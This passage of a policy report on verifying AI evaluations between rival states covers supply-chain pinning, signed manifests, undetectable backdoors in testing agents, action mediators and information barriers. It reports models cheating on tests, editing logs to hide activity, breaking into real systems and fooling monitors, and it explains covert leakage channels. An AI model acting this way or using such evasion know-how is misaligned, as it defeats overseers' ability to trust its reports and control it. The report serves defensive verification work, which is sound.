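    --hash=sha256:3b7e...c41f
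    # via harness
httpcore==1.0.9 \
    --hash=sha256:a90d...27e6
    # via httpx
h11==0.16.0 \
    --hash=sha256:51fc...8e02
    # via httpcore
```

The "via" notes show why each component is there. The harness needs httpx, which brings in at least five other packages. One of these is httpcore, which manages connections and in turn needs h11 to read and write web messages. The harness's programmers may never have heard of h11, but every task and every answer could pass through it, and a corrupt version could copy or change them. If any entry in the file has a hash, Python's standard installer, pip, requires one for every component, so it will not install an unpinned h11.

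The states should also pin the installer. PyPI began rejecting certain archives after developers discovered that two popular installers could unpack the same file differently. Two machines could therefore check the same hash and still install different programs.

### Everything else that affects the score

| Item | What the states should fix | What could change otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Hash of the complete image | A label such as "latest" moves to another image |
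| Drivers and firmware | Exact versions, and hashes of the files | An update changes the speed or the arithmetic |
| Model weights | One hash covering all the weight files | The host substitutes a weaker model |
| Tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens | Hash of its files | The model receives the same words as unfamiliar tokens and answers worse |
| Task files | Hash of each task, including any practice computer | Tasks become easier or harder |
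| Prompts | Hash of the exact text | A misprint or a hint moves the score |
| Grader | Hash of its code and, for an AI judge, of its weights, prompt and settings | A company updates the judge without changing its name |
| Random seeds | The rule for choosing them | Somebody picks the seed with the most convenient result |

The monitoring party can give the host the hashes of secret tasks without revealing the tasks, and the host can later confirm that nobody has swapped them. If a file is short, though, the host may be able to guess its contents. For example, if an answer key contains only "yes" or "no", the host can hash both words and see which one matches. The monitoring party can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it.

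A random seed is the number from which a program derives its apparently random choices, including a model's choice of words. Suppose the host's model has a 21% chance of solving each of the 500 hacking tasks. It will solve 105 on average, but in about 27% of runs it will fall below the threshold of 100 by chance. A host that could secretly try ten seeds would have a 96% chance of finding at least one with which its model scores below the threshold. If the states fixed the seed months ahead, the host could rehearse with it, so they should generate it together on the day of the test, in the same way as random constants in the code.

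### What a list of components proves

An installer uses a lock file to determine what to fetch, while people and scanning tools use a software bill of materials (SBOM) to see what a finished program contains. If somebody finds a flaw in h11, both states can search the harness's SBOM and learn within minutes whether the flaw concerns them.

The current American guidance is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in July with the NSA, the FBI and 15 agencies from other countries, none of them Chinese or Russian. For each component, it asks for:

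- name, producer, version and licence
- an identifier that tools can look up in databases of known flaws
- the hash, and the formula used to compute it
- its relationships to other components

The SBOM must also give its own author, date and version, name the software that generated it, say whether it did so before or after the build, and carry the author's signature. The hashes are new since the 2021 edition; CISA (2025) first proposed them in an August 2025 draft. The 2021 edition required only direct dependencies, but the new one covers indirect dependencies at every depth, so h11 would have to appear. The guidance also treats code copied from another project as a dependency, so Huawei would have had to list every partial copy of OpenSSL in its base station software.

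CISA lets SBOM authors leave out non-code files, which in an evaluation could include the tasks and prompts. It also explains that a signature shows who wrote an SBOM and that nobody has changed it since, but doesn't show that the list is complete. If a supplier hides a 401st component in the harness and omits it from the SBOM, the signature will still be valid. Each state should therefore generate an SBOM from its own build and compare it with the supplier's. Even a complete SBOM doesn't show whether a component is harmless, since a component with a backdoor has a name, version and hash like any other.

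The most detailed official list of what to record for AI systems is in the voluntary guidance of May 2026 from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). This guidance follows the group's shorter paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new list has fields for the hashes of models and datasets, the tokenizer and the firmware, but none for prompts, graders or random seeds, so the two states would have to add those.

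The G7 list also includes a model's size, architecture and training methods, which a host would probably refuse to disclose to a rival. Under CISA's guidance, SBOM authors should mark such fields as withheld so that readers don't mistake them for unknown, but recipients may treat an SBOM that lacks essential information as incomplete. The monitoring party can manage without most of these details if it has the hash of the weights.

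Rival states could use the two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, without adopting Western guidance, because both are international standards. CycloneDX has a "machine-learning-model" component type, to which authors can attach a model card describing the model's training. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for checking AI SBOMs automatically, records datasets in CycloneDX as components of type "data". Since version 3.0, SPDX has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields for training, known limitations and the source of the data. In either format, the states can list prompts and task files as ordinary files with hashes.

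### Signed records of how a file was made

A provenance attestation records who built a file, from what, and by which process. The in-toto framework, which researchers led by New York University published in 2019, links such records into a chain. The project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps, the keys that may be used to sign each step, and the files each step may use and produce. Whoever carries out a step then signs the hashes of the files before and after it.

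The review of the harness would end with source code whose hash is S. The build would start from that code and produce a program with hash P, which the test machine would receive. If somebody changed one line between the review and the build, the source hash in the build record would no longer match S and the check would fail. In-toto can also require several signers for one step and reject the result if their hashes differ, which suits a build that both states repeat.

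SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google introduced in 2021, grades how hard such records are to forge. Its levels for builds are:

| Level | Requirement | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anything |
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the file | Write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Interfere with the service while it builds |
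| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Corrupt the service itself, or feed it malicious source code |

Level 3 still depends on the operator of the build service being honest. If two rival states each build the software and the results match, that gives them better evidence than a level 3 record from either state.

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes the need to guard a signing key for years. The signer's computer creates a single-use key, and the signer logs in through a company such as GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the key to that identity. The computer signs the file, enters the signature in a public log and discards the key. PyPI adopted attestations signed this way in November 2024, and Nvidia began signing AI models in its online catalogue in July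 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* (2025).

The log is a *transparency log*, which means the operator can add entries but can't remove any without being noticed. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash is left. In a log of a billion entries, about 30 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is included. Changing an old entry would change the top hash, so anyone who had kept the earlier top hash could detect the change.

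A state that watches the log will notice if a thief uses its identity to sign something, but by then the malicious file may already be running. The log's operator could also show each state a different log, unless the states compare top hashes. Two rivals would probably prefer a private log, with a full copy in each country, since entries in a public log could reveal when they were preparing a test.

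### How attackers got into widely used components

In 2024, a backdoor was found in xz, software that most versions of Linux include. It came from one of xz's own maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan and had contributed for more than two years. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes how he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and traced the problem to xz. He found that part of the backdoor was only in the release archives of versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The public repository contained other parts, but these were harmless without a build instruction that the repository lacked, according to a Red Hat advisory quoted by TechTarget.

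Someone who reviewed only the repository would therefore have missed the trigger. Checking the signature would not have helped either, because Jia Tan had created and signed the malicious archives, as the original maintainer confirmed in a statement archived by Openwall (2024). Comparing the archives with the repository would have revealed the extra instruction, but it might not have looked suspicious because release archives often contain generated build files.

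Attackers have compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. On 24 March, its automated build ran the corrupted Trivy scanner, which LiteLLM had not pinned, and the scanner stole the token for publishing on PyPI. The attackers then published two malicious versions that stole passwords and keys. The malware in the second version ran as soon as Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, as Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times in the roughly two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. The malware was discovered because a bug in it crashed machines, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026). LiteLLM's official container image, which had pinned components, was unaffected,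 according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

The second attack went through LiteLLM's own release process. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the sequence:

1. In May the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but did not revoke the key.
2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and stole an access token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation. With that token the attacker obtained those of two engineers.
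3. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release program, then made it fetch code from a malicious repository.
4. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.
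5. On 21 October the company's systems built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, according to figures from the security company Wiz that Martin (2026) cites in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

| Would it have stopped the attack? | xz, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
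| Pinning an earlier version by hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting three days before using a new release | No, version 5.6.0 was public for almost five weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Checking the publisher's signature | No, a maintainer signed it | Only if LiteLLM had already signed every release | No, the company's systems signed it |
| Building from the public repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An SBOM | No, but it would have helped to find affected machines | The same | The same |

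In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's one-use keys. A signature is now valid if it comes from a particular release program on GitHub, according to LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide*. The October attacker had altered the repository that holds this program, so the new kind of signature would probably have been valid on the malicious version too.

Using fewer components also helps. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and of mistralai, the French company Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM was safe that time because it contacts Mistral's models through httpx instead of the mistralai package.

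Pinning a component also preserves any malicious code in it. If the two states had pinned xz 5.6.1 in March 2024, every copy of the harness would have contained the xz backdoor, and every later hash check would have passed. The states should therefore prefer versions that have been public for months over the newest release. They also need a way to replace a pinned component after approval.

### Two states, two signatures

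If one key were enough to approve the harness, whichever state held it could approve a corrupt version alone. A neutral keyholder would not settle the matter, since customers of Crypto AG also relied on a neutral country. Each state should instead keep its own key at home. Both states already sign the compiled harness, and they can extend this to everything else by listing the hashes of all the pinned items in one file, the manifest. The test machine may then start the harness only if:

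- every file on the machine matches its hash in the manifest
- the manifest carries one valid signature from the host and one from the monitoring party
- its serial number is no lower than that of the last manifest both states approved, so that nobody can bring back an old version with a known flaw
- any change to this rule, or to the list of valid keys, also carries both signatures

Suppose the host replaces h11 with a version that changes the model's answers. The hash of h11 changes, so the host has to write a new manifest. The host can sign this manifest, but the machine will not start without the monitoring party's signature.

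The last condition addresses the weakness that Jensen and Wang acknowledge in LiteLLM's arrangement. The approval rule required two people, but the owner's account could have removed the rule. Each state should also sign only a manifest that it has recomputed from its own build, because a state that signs whatever its rival sends adds no protection.

To guard against loss and theft, each state could hold three keys in different places and use two of them for every approval. The rule must require two keys from each state, because if it accepted any two of the six, either state could approve a tool alone.

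The rule also depends on the program that checks the signatures, which runs on the host's machine. The monitoring party therefore needs evidence from something the host cannot alter, such as a separate device like the Hash Box or a protected area of the processor.

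## Limiting what testing agents can do

The manifest can list a testing agent's weights like any other file, but a matching hash shows only that the agent is the one both states approved. Their engineers can review the code around the agent, but they can't tell from its weights what it was trained to do, and whoever trained it could have made it misbehave when it encounters a hidden trigger. For example, the agent might stop testing early whenever the host's model uses a certain phrase, or search the disks of any machine whose clock is set to the host's time zone.

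The manifest should also fix the agent's instructions and background documents. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an AI auditor's findings can depend on the material it receives. In one group of audits, GPT-5.6 produced usable results only when it had a real codebase to work with, because it refused the other audits. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) adds that if the auditing agents change between two tests, a different result may come from them rather than from the model under test.

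### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some triggers will escape any practical test. Their proofs concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, for example loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse.

One of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe uses digital signatures and works in any classifier. The attacker adds a small signature checker, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. A tester without the secret key has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute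 but impractical to reverse (one-way functions). An inspector who has the weights might notice the checker, which their method doesn't try to hide, but could not trigger it without the key.

A host that could plant something similar in a testing agent could train its own model to include a signed phrase in its answers, which would make the agent test that model leniently. Trials of the agent on other models would not reveal this behavior.

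Their other backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. One of these classifies an input x by the sign of this sum:

w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂·cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

The g and b values are meant to be random, and training sets only the w values. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but uses g and b values that only look random and contain a hidden pattern. Because of this pattern, adding a small secret vector to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which changes the sign of every term and makes the classifier give the opposite answer. Telling these values from random ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption methods rely on the same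 problems.

Testing agents are far larger networks, and training changes all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern could survive such training. Their proof therefore doesn't show that a modern agent can hide a backdoor from an inspector who has its weights, but no known method can rule one out. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client and the trainer could generate the random numbers together, with proof that the training ran as agreed. Two states could do this only if they trained an agent from scratch. Further training of a finished agent may not help, because an attacker can build a network that such training leaves unchanged.

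*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more reassuring result about attackers who can only poison the training data, by adding examples that teach the model when to misbehave. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach the model its trigger, an inspector with 1,000 similar examples can repeat the training and learn the trigger too. But the inspector first has to find inputs that set off the misbehavior. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the trigger directly into the weights, as a state that supplies the agent could.

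Scanners can find some triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one from Microsoft that detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 small models tested, but from none of 16 when the attacker had prepared for the method. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that recognised four of five backdoored files, but rated the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". A state that wanted to plant a backdoor could run every published scanner on its agent and adjust the weights until the agent passed.

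### Limits that the agent cannot change

The states therefore have to limit the damage that a corrupt agent could do, because instructing it to behave is not enough. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Cheating occurred in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, and 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

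Several evaluations in 2026 showed why the agent should have no network access. The agents in these evaluations were the models being tested, but a testing agent may have the same skills. In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise with open internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had not told the agents to avoid such behaviour, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction.

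Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests whose instructions said there was no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude models broke into three organisations' systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised its earlier view that the models had simply mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It now thought the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

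Blocking internet access but leaving a shared internal service reachable also failed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two states should therefore put the agent on a separate network with no shared services, and try to break out of that network themselves before the test starts.

The agent still has to act inside that network. To control its actions there, the states can put a *mediator*, a program that carries out the agent's actions, between the agent and everything else, including the tested model. The agent proposes an action, and the mediator carries it out only if it is on a list of permitted actions. Jin and Jiao (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a system built on this separation. Both work for bodies under China's Ministry of Public Security, so a Chinese host might find the approach familiar. They claim no formal guarantee, but *Agenra*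 (2026) describes a mediator whose core has formally proved properties. This mediator deducts each action from a fixed quota before the action takes place, and nothing the agent reads can change the mediator's rules. In the invented agreement, the mediator would be part of the small core that both states read line by line.

Such checks need not weaken the test. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few fixed rules could help an agent complete more tasks by blocking mistakes it could not undo.

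The mediator should also enforce the budgets for steps, time and tokens, and keep the log of every proposal, decision and reply. It signs each entry and includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can delete an entry from the middle unnoticed. The agent must not be able to edit this log. In AISI's most serious case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the same records can support checks during a run and an investigation afterwards.

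### Keeping the scoring out of reach

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. A year later, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model checked attempted to cheat in some runs of its hacking tests. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was unreliable.

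Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long software tasks can take a human before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes only half of them. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

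If the harness core scores the answers on its own machine, the answer key should be there too, and neither the testing agent nor the host's model should be able to log in. The machine accepts answers in a fixed format. Because GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, the scorer should return only "right" or "wrong" and limit the number of attempts. These restrictions protect the scoring code, but a model can still reach a right answer by a forbidden shortcut, so someone has to read the log.

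### Text that steers the agent or the grader

The testing agent reads what the host's model writes, so a host could train its model to produce text that persuades the agent to change its plan or stop. One defence is to separate instructions from data. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a mediator that trusts the task instructions but not free text the agent has read. For example, it can allow a payment the user requested but still reject a recipient whose name comes from a document. In an evaluation, nothing the tested model writes should be able to change the permitted actions, the budget or the scoring rule. Even with this defence, the model could convince the agent that a solvable task is hopeless.

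AI graders have the same weakness. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote agents' written reasoning but left their actions unchanged. This alone increased the rate at which AI judges accepted failed attempts by up to 90%. Giving the judges better instructions and more computation reduced the effect but didn't remove it. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) found that text planted in scientific papers could also raise their scores from AI reviewers, and that stronger models were more resistant but not immune.

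AI monitors can make similar mistakes. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort.

A grader is harder to mislead if it sees evidence instead of explanations. For a hacking task, the evidence could be a secret string that the model had to find, which a fixed program can check. If the states need an AI judge, they should also be careful about its written marking rules. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how edits to those rules can bias a judge on chosen subjects while it still does well on the usual validation tests. A state could propose such an edit openly during negotiations, so before signing, the states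 should compare the judge's marks with those of human graders on new answers of the kind it will mark.

### A run of 200 steps

Suppose the host's model solves 95 of the 500 hacking tasks (19%) on its own. The specification lets a testing agent work with the model on the other 405, in case poor instructions caused the failures, and any task they solve counts towards the 20% threshold. The agent may rephrase a task and give general advice, but it must not give away the solution. It has up to 250 steps per task. On one task it stops after 200 without success:

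| Steps | What the agent does | What the mediator can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Reads the task and the record of the failed attempt | The files are on the permitted list | Nothing |
| 60 | Runs the model's commands on the practice computer | Each command matches the model's reply, and the target is on the practice network | Nothing |
| 90 | Sends messages to the model | Their number and length | Whether advice gives away the solution, or a question seeks a military secret |
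| 20 | Runs short programs of its own in a sealed compartment | Time, memory and lack of network access | Whether the programs serve the task |
| 10 | Resets the practice computer | The number of resets | Whether a reset destroyed useful progress |
| 7 | Submits an answer | The format and the number of attempts | Whether the model used a forbidden shortcut |
| 1 | Stops | Nothing, since the agent may always stop | Whether it gave up too early |

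Fixed rules are enough to judge 72 of the 200 steps. Any of the other 128 could pass the mediator's checks and still be unfair or harmful. The mediator would block and log a request from the agent to read the answer key, but it can't distinguish a general hint from one that gives away the answer.

Checking each step alone also misses some problems, because 90 individually harmless questions could together reveal a secret. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the big cloud companies' permission systems don't consider whether an action is safe given earlier ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) offers a language for rules that take earlier actions into account. The states could use it to forbid the agent from sending messages after it has opened a certain file, but they would have to anticipate each dangerous sequence.

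Now suppose the agent helps the model solve eight more tasks, raising the total to 103 (20.6%), above the threshold. The host objects that the agent gave away the solution in four of the eight runs. Without those four, the total is 99 (19.8%). If each successful run has about 128 steps that need judgement, and a reviewer spends a minute on each step, reading all eight runs takes about 17 hours. That is feasible, but reviewers from the two states may still disagree. The mediator could require approval from both, but it can check only that they approved, not that they judged correctly. *Agenra* acknowledges the same limit in its own design.

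The states could avoid this dispute by limiting the agent to a list of approved messages, though it would then adapt less well to the model's mistakes. They could instead let a neutral reviewer decide, or they could agree beforehand that disputed solutions don't count. That rule favours the host, which could dispute every solution.

The 397 runs that end in failure are harder to judge because a corrupt agent that gives up early leaves a log that looks like an ordinary failure. The monitoring party could compare how long the agent keeps trying with the host's model and with other models of similar ability. If the agent usually stops after 150 steps with the host's model and after 230 with the others, the monitoring party has reason to suspect a trigger, but the host's model may have reached a dead end sooner.

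## Keeping the tool from leaking weights and secrets

The log that would help the monitoring party judge a testing agent also contains the secret tasks, the model's answers and details of the host's machines. Neither state would let the other take such a log home, so most of what happens in a test has to stay behind an information barrier.

In a nuclear inspection, the barrier hides a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum (the number of rays at each energy), which depends on the amount and arrangement of its nuclear materials. An inspector could use the spectrum to confirm that the warhead is genuine, but also to work out parts of its design. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes a barrier that encloses the detectors and their computers and shows inspectors only a red or green light. The barrier also keeps signals out, so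 nobody can operate a hidden switch from outside. If somebody opens the equipment while a secret object is present, a watchdog shuts the equipment down and erases the data.

The best-known design of this kind is Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which dates from about 2000. Its tamper-proof enclosure holds two computers, one for the secret "red" side and one for the open "black" side. A measurement runs as follows:

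1. The detector measures a reference warhead that both parties accept as genuine. Inspectors might pick one at random from the host's missiles and watch the host remove it.
2. The secret side condenses the spectrum (in a later version, from 1,024 energy channels to 16) and stores it as a template.
3. The detector measures the object under inspection, and the secret side compares the two spectra.
4. The open side, which handles all messages to and from the user, receives only the outcome.

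*A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing such systems further, into simple modules through which data can flow in only one direction. The processor then can't send commands back to the detector to alter the measurement. It also has less information to leak, because an earlier module has condensed the spectrum. An output module displays only agreed information.

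### Doubts about a green light

A barrier that hides everything from the inspectors also hides cheating. Princeton professor Alexander Glaser gives an example in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*. When Russian inspectors visited the United States in the early 2000s, the Americans did not let them examine secret weapon components and showed them a detector's green light instead. One of the Russians remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

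In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) found that almost thirty years of research had produced no barrier that both sides would accept, which they blame on a lack of trust in the electronics. An earlier prototype of theirs, described in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser), ran Linux on a modern circuit board whose design was not fully public. Their next device used an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s.

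The Apple's processor, the MOS 6502, was designed in the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser argue that such a slow chip leaves little room for hidden functions. They also think it implausible that a 1970s manufacturer planted a backdoor for an inspection device nobody had yet specified.

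In their device, a circuit card measures the voltage pulse that each gamma ray produces in the detector. The program sorts 262,144 pulses into 256 channels, which takes two to three minutes, and then merges the channels into 12 bands. It compares these with the template by computing

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the measured count in band i and Tᵢ is the template's count. Suppose one band has 20,000 counts in the template and 21,500 in the measurement. The difference is 1,500, and 1,500² divided by 20,000 is 112.5. Kütt and Glaser provisionally set the limit at 100, so this band alone would fail the object. Random variation adds only about 1 per band.

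They made their template from a cobalt-60 source. They then measured that source 150 times and a false "warhead", made by placing a little caesium-137 near the cobalt, another 150 times. The two sets of results were clearly separate. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, and the design costs about $250.

These were small laboratory sources, not warheads. The states would still have to negotiate the limit and protect the secret template. Inspectors would also need proof that the chip is a real 6502. The chip's age is part of the argument for trusting it, but a company still makes the 6502, so a chip with the right markings could be new. Kütt and Glaser suggest checking chips with X-ray microscopes or finding a way to confirm their age.

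### An information barrier for an AI model

TRIS protects only the host's secrets, but a barrier for an AI evaluation must protect the monitoring party's tasks too. In the invented agreement on hacking tasks, the equipment could have three parts:

| Part | What it holds | What leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Model side, on AI chips | The weights, the inference software and the task the model is working on | The model's text, to the scoring side only |
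| Scoring side, with the harness core | All 500 tasks, the answer key, the model's answers and the log | Tasks, to the model side; one number from 0 to 100, to the open side |
| Open side | The pass rate | The pass rate, to both states at a fixed time |

The link between the scoring side and the open side should be one-way. An optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other can carry data in only one direction. The model side and the scoring side need a two-way link to send tasks to the model and return its answers, so the model side should have no other connection.

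Before the test, each state examines spare copies of the scoring and open sides and puts its own seals on the machines that will run. Nobody opens those machines during the test, but the host still needs to know what is leaving the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a method that doesn't require the host to trust the sending device. They designed it for monitoring whole data centres, where the monitoring party's device sends out hashes of the traffic. A passive splitter divides the light in the fibre and gives the host a copy of every message. A second device, controlled by the host, retimes the messages so that pauses cannot carry hidden data. In an evaluation, the host could use this method to confirm that the only message is a number from 0 to 100.

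The part that releases the number could be as simple as Kütt and Glaser's device. It only has to count to 500 and display a percentage, which a 6502 can do. This part would limit a leak even if the software behind it were corrupt. It would not satisfy the Russian visitor, though, because the host's machines could feed it a false count. Nobody can check the hardware that runs the model as thoroughly as a 6502, because an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 billion transistors.

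After the test, the host keeps any machine that has held its weights, so the monitoring party wants its tasks erased first. If the machines have no disks and load everything into memory, switching them off erases most of the data. But chips also contain small permanent memories for their firmware, where a malicious program could save a few tasks. Both states could watch technicians destroy the removable storage, but the host will not let them destroy its AI chips after every test.

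### How much a pass rate can carry

A corrupt tool could ignore the model's answers and report percentages that encode a secret piece by piece. A report with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits. A pass rate in whole percent has 101 possible values, so it can carry about 6.7 bits. At that rate, 39 reports could carry a 256-bit encryption key.

| What leaves after each run | Bits per run | Runs to leak a 256-bit key | Runs to leak a terabyte |
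|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below the threshold | 1 | 256 | 8 trillion |
| Pass rate in steps of 5% | 4.4 | 59 | 1.8 trillion |
| Pass rate in whole percent | 6.7 | 39 | 1.2 trillion |
| Exact number of solved tasks | 9.0 | 29 | 890 billion |
| A result for each of the 500 tasks | 500 | 1 | 16 billion |
| Full transcripts, at 5 million tokens per task and 16 bits per token | 40 billion | 1 | 200 |

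The pass rate is too small to reveal much about the weights, but transcripts are not. Checking transcripts afterwards reduces the leak but does not eliminate it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even if inspectors rerun the model to check its text, about 0.1 bits per token can remain hidden, because small variations in the chips' arithmetic allow more than one acceptable answer. At that rate, the transcripts in the table could hide 250 million bits per run. In their worst case, a data centre with 200,000 AI chips serving customers at full capacity could leak a terabyte in under three days.

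Companies can use similar limits against ordinary thieves. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) limits outbound bandwidth from the enclaves that hold model weights and requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media.

A leaked key is dangerous if the monitoring party has already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights. The host can encrypt its stored weights with a new key after every test, so that leaked pieces of the old key are useless for any copy stolen later. It can also keep the key away from the test machines. Limiting the number of runs helps too, because ten pass rates a year, each rounded to a whole percent, could carry only 67 bits in total. If the states want more runs to reduce the effect of chance, the scoring side can average the results and release one number.

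A tool can leak less per run if its scores must stay plausible. If a shift of more than two points either way would arouse suspicion, the tool can send only one of five values per run and needs 111 runs to leak the key. Erasing the tool's state between runs makes leaking harder still, because the tool then has no record of which piece it sent last. It could still use the date to choose the next piece, so the harness should not have access to the date.

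Rounding to the nearest percent can make a model appear to have reached the threshold when it hasn't. A model that solves 99 of the 500 tasks has a pass rate of 19.8%, which rounds to 20%. The tool should always round down, so that 99 solved tasks give 19% and 100 give 20%. Rounding down to steps of 5% also works with this threshold, but it would hide a rise from 15% to 19% that both states might want to know about.

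Secrecy limits the detail the monitoring party receives. If the tool reports 12% when everybody expected 25%, the model may be weak, or half the practice computers may have crashed. Polack and colleagues suggest that a design might also show the level of confidence in a result or the reason a measurement failed, but each addition increases the capacity of the channel through which a corrupt tool could leak secrets. Adding four status codes (for example "normal", "some crashes", "many crashes" and "invalid") raises that capacity from 6.7 to 8.7 bits and reduces the number of runs needed to leak the key from 39 to 30. If the display also gave the task at which a run crashed, a corrupt tool could send a message by faking a crash at a chosen task.

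Nuclear verification offers a better way to get details. In the open mode that Kouzes and Fuller describe, inspectors see the full data, but only from unclassified test objects. The two states could likewise run the harness on a public model with complete logs to find faults, then run it on the host's model with only the pass rate visible. The tool should be unable to detect which mode it is in, since otherwise it could work correctly only when people can see the logs. For faults that appear only with the host's model, the states could keep the log in the host's building, encrypted under two keys, and open it together if they agree to investigate.

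### Keeping the tasks from the host

A host that learns the tasks can train its model to fail them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the host could also train the model to behave safely only on the tasks it knows. A company that wants high scores may be tempted to train its model to pass the tests, which Beers and Toner (2025) call "teaching to the test" in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. Test data can also get into a model's training data by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

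The tasks are harder to hide than the weights because the model has to read them. If the machine is unprotected, the states should therefore use each task only once. A stock of 5,000 tasks would last for ten tests of 500 before the writers had to produce more. For example, MLCommons, an industry consortium, already keeps a reserve of prompts for its AILuminate safety test, and no model had processed any of them until Trask and colleagues used some.

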